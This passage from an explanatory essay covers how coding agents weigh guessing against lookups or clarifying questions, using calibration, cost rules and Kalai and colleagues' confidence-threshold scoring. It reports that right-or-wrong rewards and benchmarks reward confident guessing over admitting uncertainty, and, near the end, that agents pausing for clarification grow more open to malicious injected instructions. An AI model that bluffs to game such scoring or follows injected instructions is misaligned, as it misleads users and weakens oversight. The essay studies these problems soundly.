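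The third way is to generate several answers and see how often they agree. This fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, as models often did with invented package names. An agent using agreement as its estimate would be completely confident in a package that doesn't exist. The same problem can occur when a model interprets a request, as Richter and Papadakis showed with programs that consistently implemented the wrong reading.

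These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which method is best for code. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which methods that were well calibrated on average often failed to separate right answers from wrong ones to the same question. They also point out that most systems decide whether to use a tool without accounting for errors in its output, so q can be as uncertain as p.

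An agent can be sure how to make a change but unsure whether the owner wants it. For example, it may know that `max_network_retries` is the right parameter for dropped connections but not whether the owner meant dropped connections. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model estimate its confidence in the action separately from its uncertainty about the request and reports that this improves decisions about when to ask.

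For public facts, measured error rates can replace the model's own estimate. Suppose L is 60 minutes and a lookup takes 1 minute. With GPT-4o's success rates from the CloudAPIBench tests, the expected time for common functions is 3.8 minutes with recall and 28.2 with a lookup. For rare functions, it is 36.8 minutes with recall and 32.3 with a lookup. An agent could therefore choose correctly between the two if it knew only how common a function was. These rates are for a 2024 model with a deliberately unreliable search, so a current agent would need new ones.

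Kalai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect more errors on rare facts. They show that if 20% of facts with no learnable pattern, such as birthdays, appear only once in the training data, a model should get at least about 20% of such facts overall wrong immediately after pretraining. This applies only partly to function names, because they follow conventions.

### Grading that makes guessing pay

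Training can also make a model's confidence less reliable. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding a model only for right answers often worsens its calibration, because the model loses nothing by guessing. The paper adds a penalty to the reward, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). A model that is right 70% of the time has an average penalty of 0.21 if it says 70%, and 0.30 if it says 100%. Training with this reward improved both accuracy and calibration.

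Benchmarks create the same incentive as right-or-wrong rewards. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine was SWE-bench, where a fix either passes the tests or doesn't, so an agent that stops to ask a question scores no better than one that submits a wrong fix. A search tool doesn't change this, because guessing is still the best strategy whenever the search fails.

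Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and scoring it accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper's text gives 2 points for 75%, which doesn't match its formula.)

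The cost rule can supply the threshold. In the payment example, the agent should ask about declined cards if it is less than about 78% sure, which corresponds to a penalty of about 3.6 points for a wrong guess. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base penalties on real harm, because the harm depends on the problem and the user. Even an arbitrary threshold is useful, because an evaluator can raise it and check whether the model answers less often and makes fewer mistakes. Unlike Ask-F1, this tests whether an agent asks more when a mistake would have worse consequences.

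### Objections to the rule

A single rule can work even though the time needed to get an answer varies widely between users. An owner watching the screen might answer in a minute, while an agent working overnight might wait eight hours. With the figures in the table, asking about declined cards is worthwhile only if it takes less than 27 minutes, so the agent should ask an owner who is present and make a safe assumption overnight. LookOut let users set the values of the outcomes or the two thresholds, and a coding agent could offer a similar setting.

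The time a person loses to an interruption is also hard to measure. The ten minutes in the example is an assumption, and the true figure depends on what the person is doing. Horvitz found that users wanted LookOut to wait longer before offering help with longer emails, so LookOut adjusted its timing to the length of the message. A coding agent can also reduce the disruption by sending the question and continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

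Small decisions can also add up. Suppose an agent makes 40 decisions, each with a 98% chance of being right and a loss of 5 minutes if wrong. The expected loss is only 0.1 minutes per decision, so none justifies a question, but there is a 55% chance that at least one is wrong. If the losses just add up, the expected total is 4 minutes and guessing is still right. If a single mistake can ruin the whole program, L has to include that damage, and the agent may need to look up or ask about more of the decisions. It can also list the small decisions together for the user to review.

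Calculating the value of every possible question would itself take a lot of computation. CONTRA's behavioral test can reduce the number of questions to evaluate, since L is zero if both answers lead to programs that do the same thing.

*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents become more vulnerable to malicious instructions when they pause for clarification, so c_ask should also include this risk.

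The hardest problem arises when the agent doesn't notice that it has a decision to make. An agent that sees only one meaning of "retries" in effect sets p to 1, so the expected cost of recall is zero however large L is. Better cost estimates can't correct this. The agent first has to look for other readings of the request, or the harness has to require a check for certain kinds of action, such as charging a customer.
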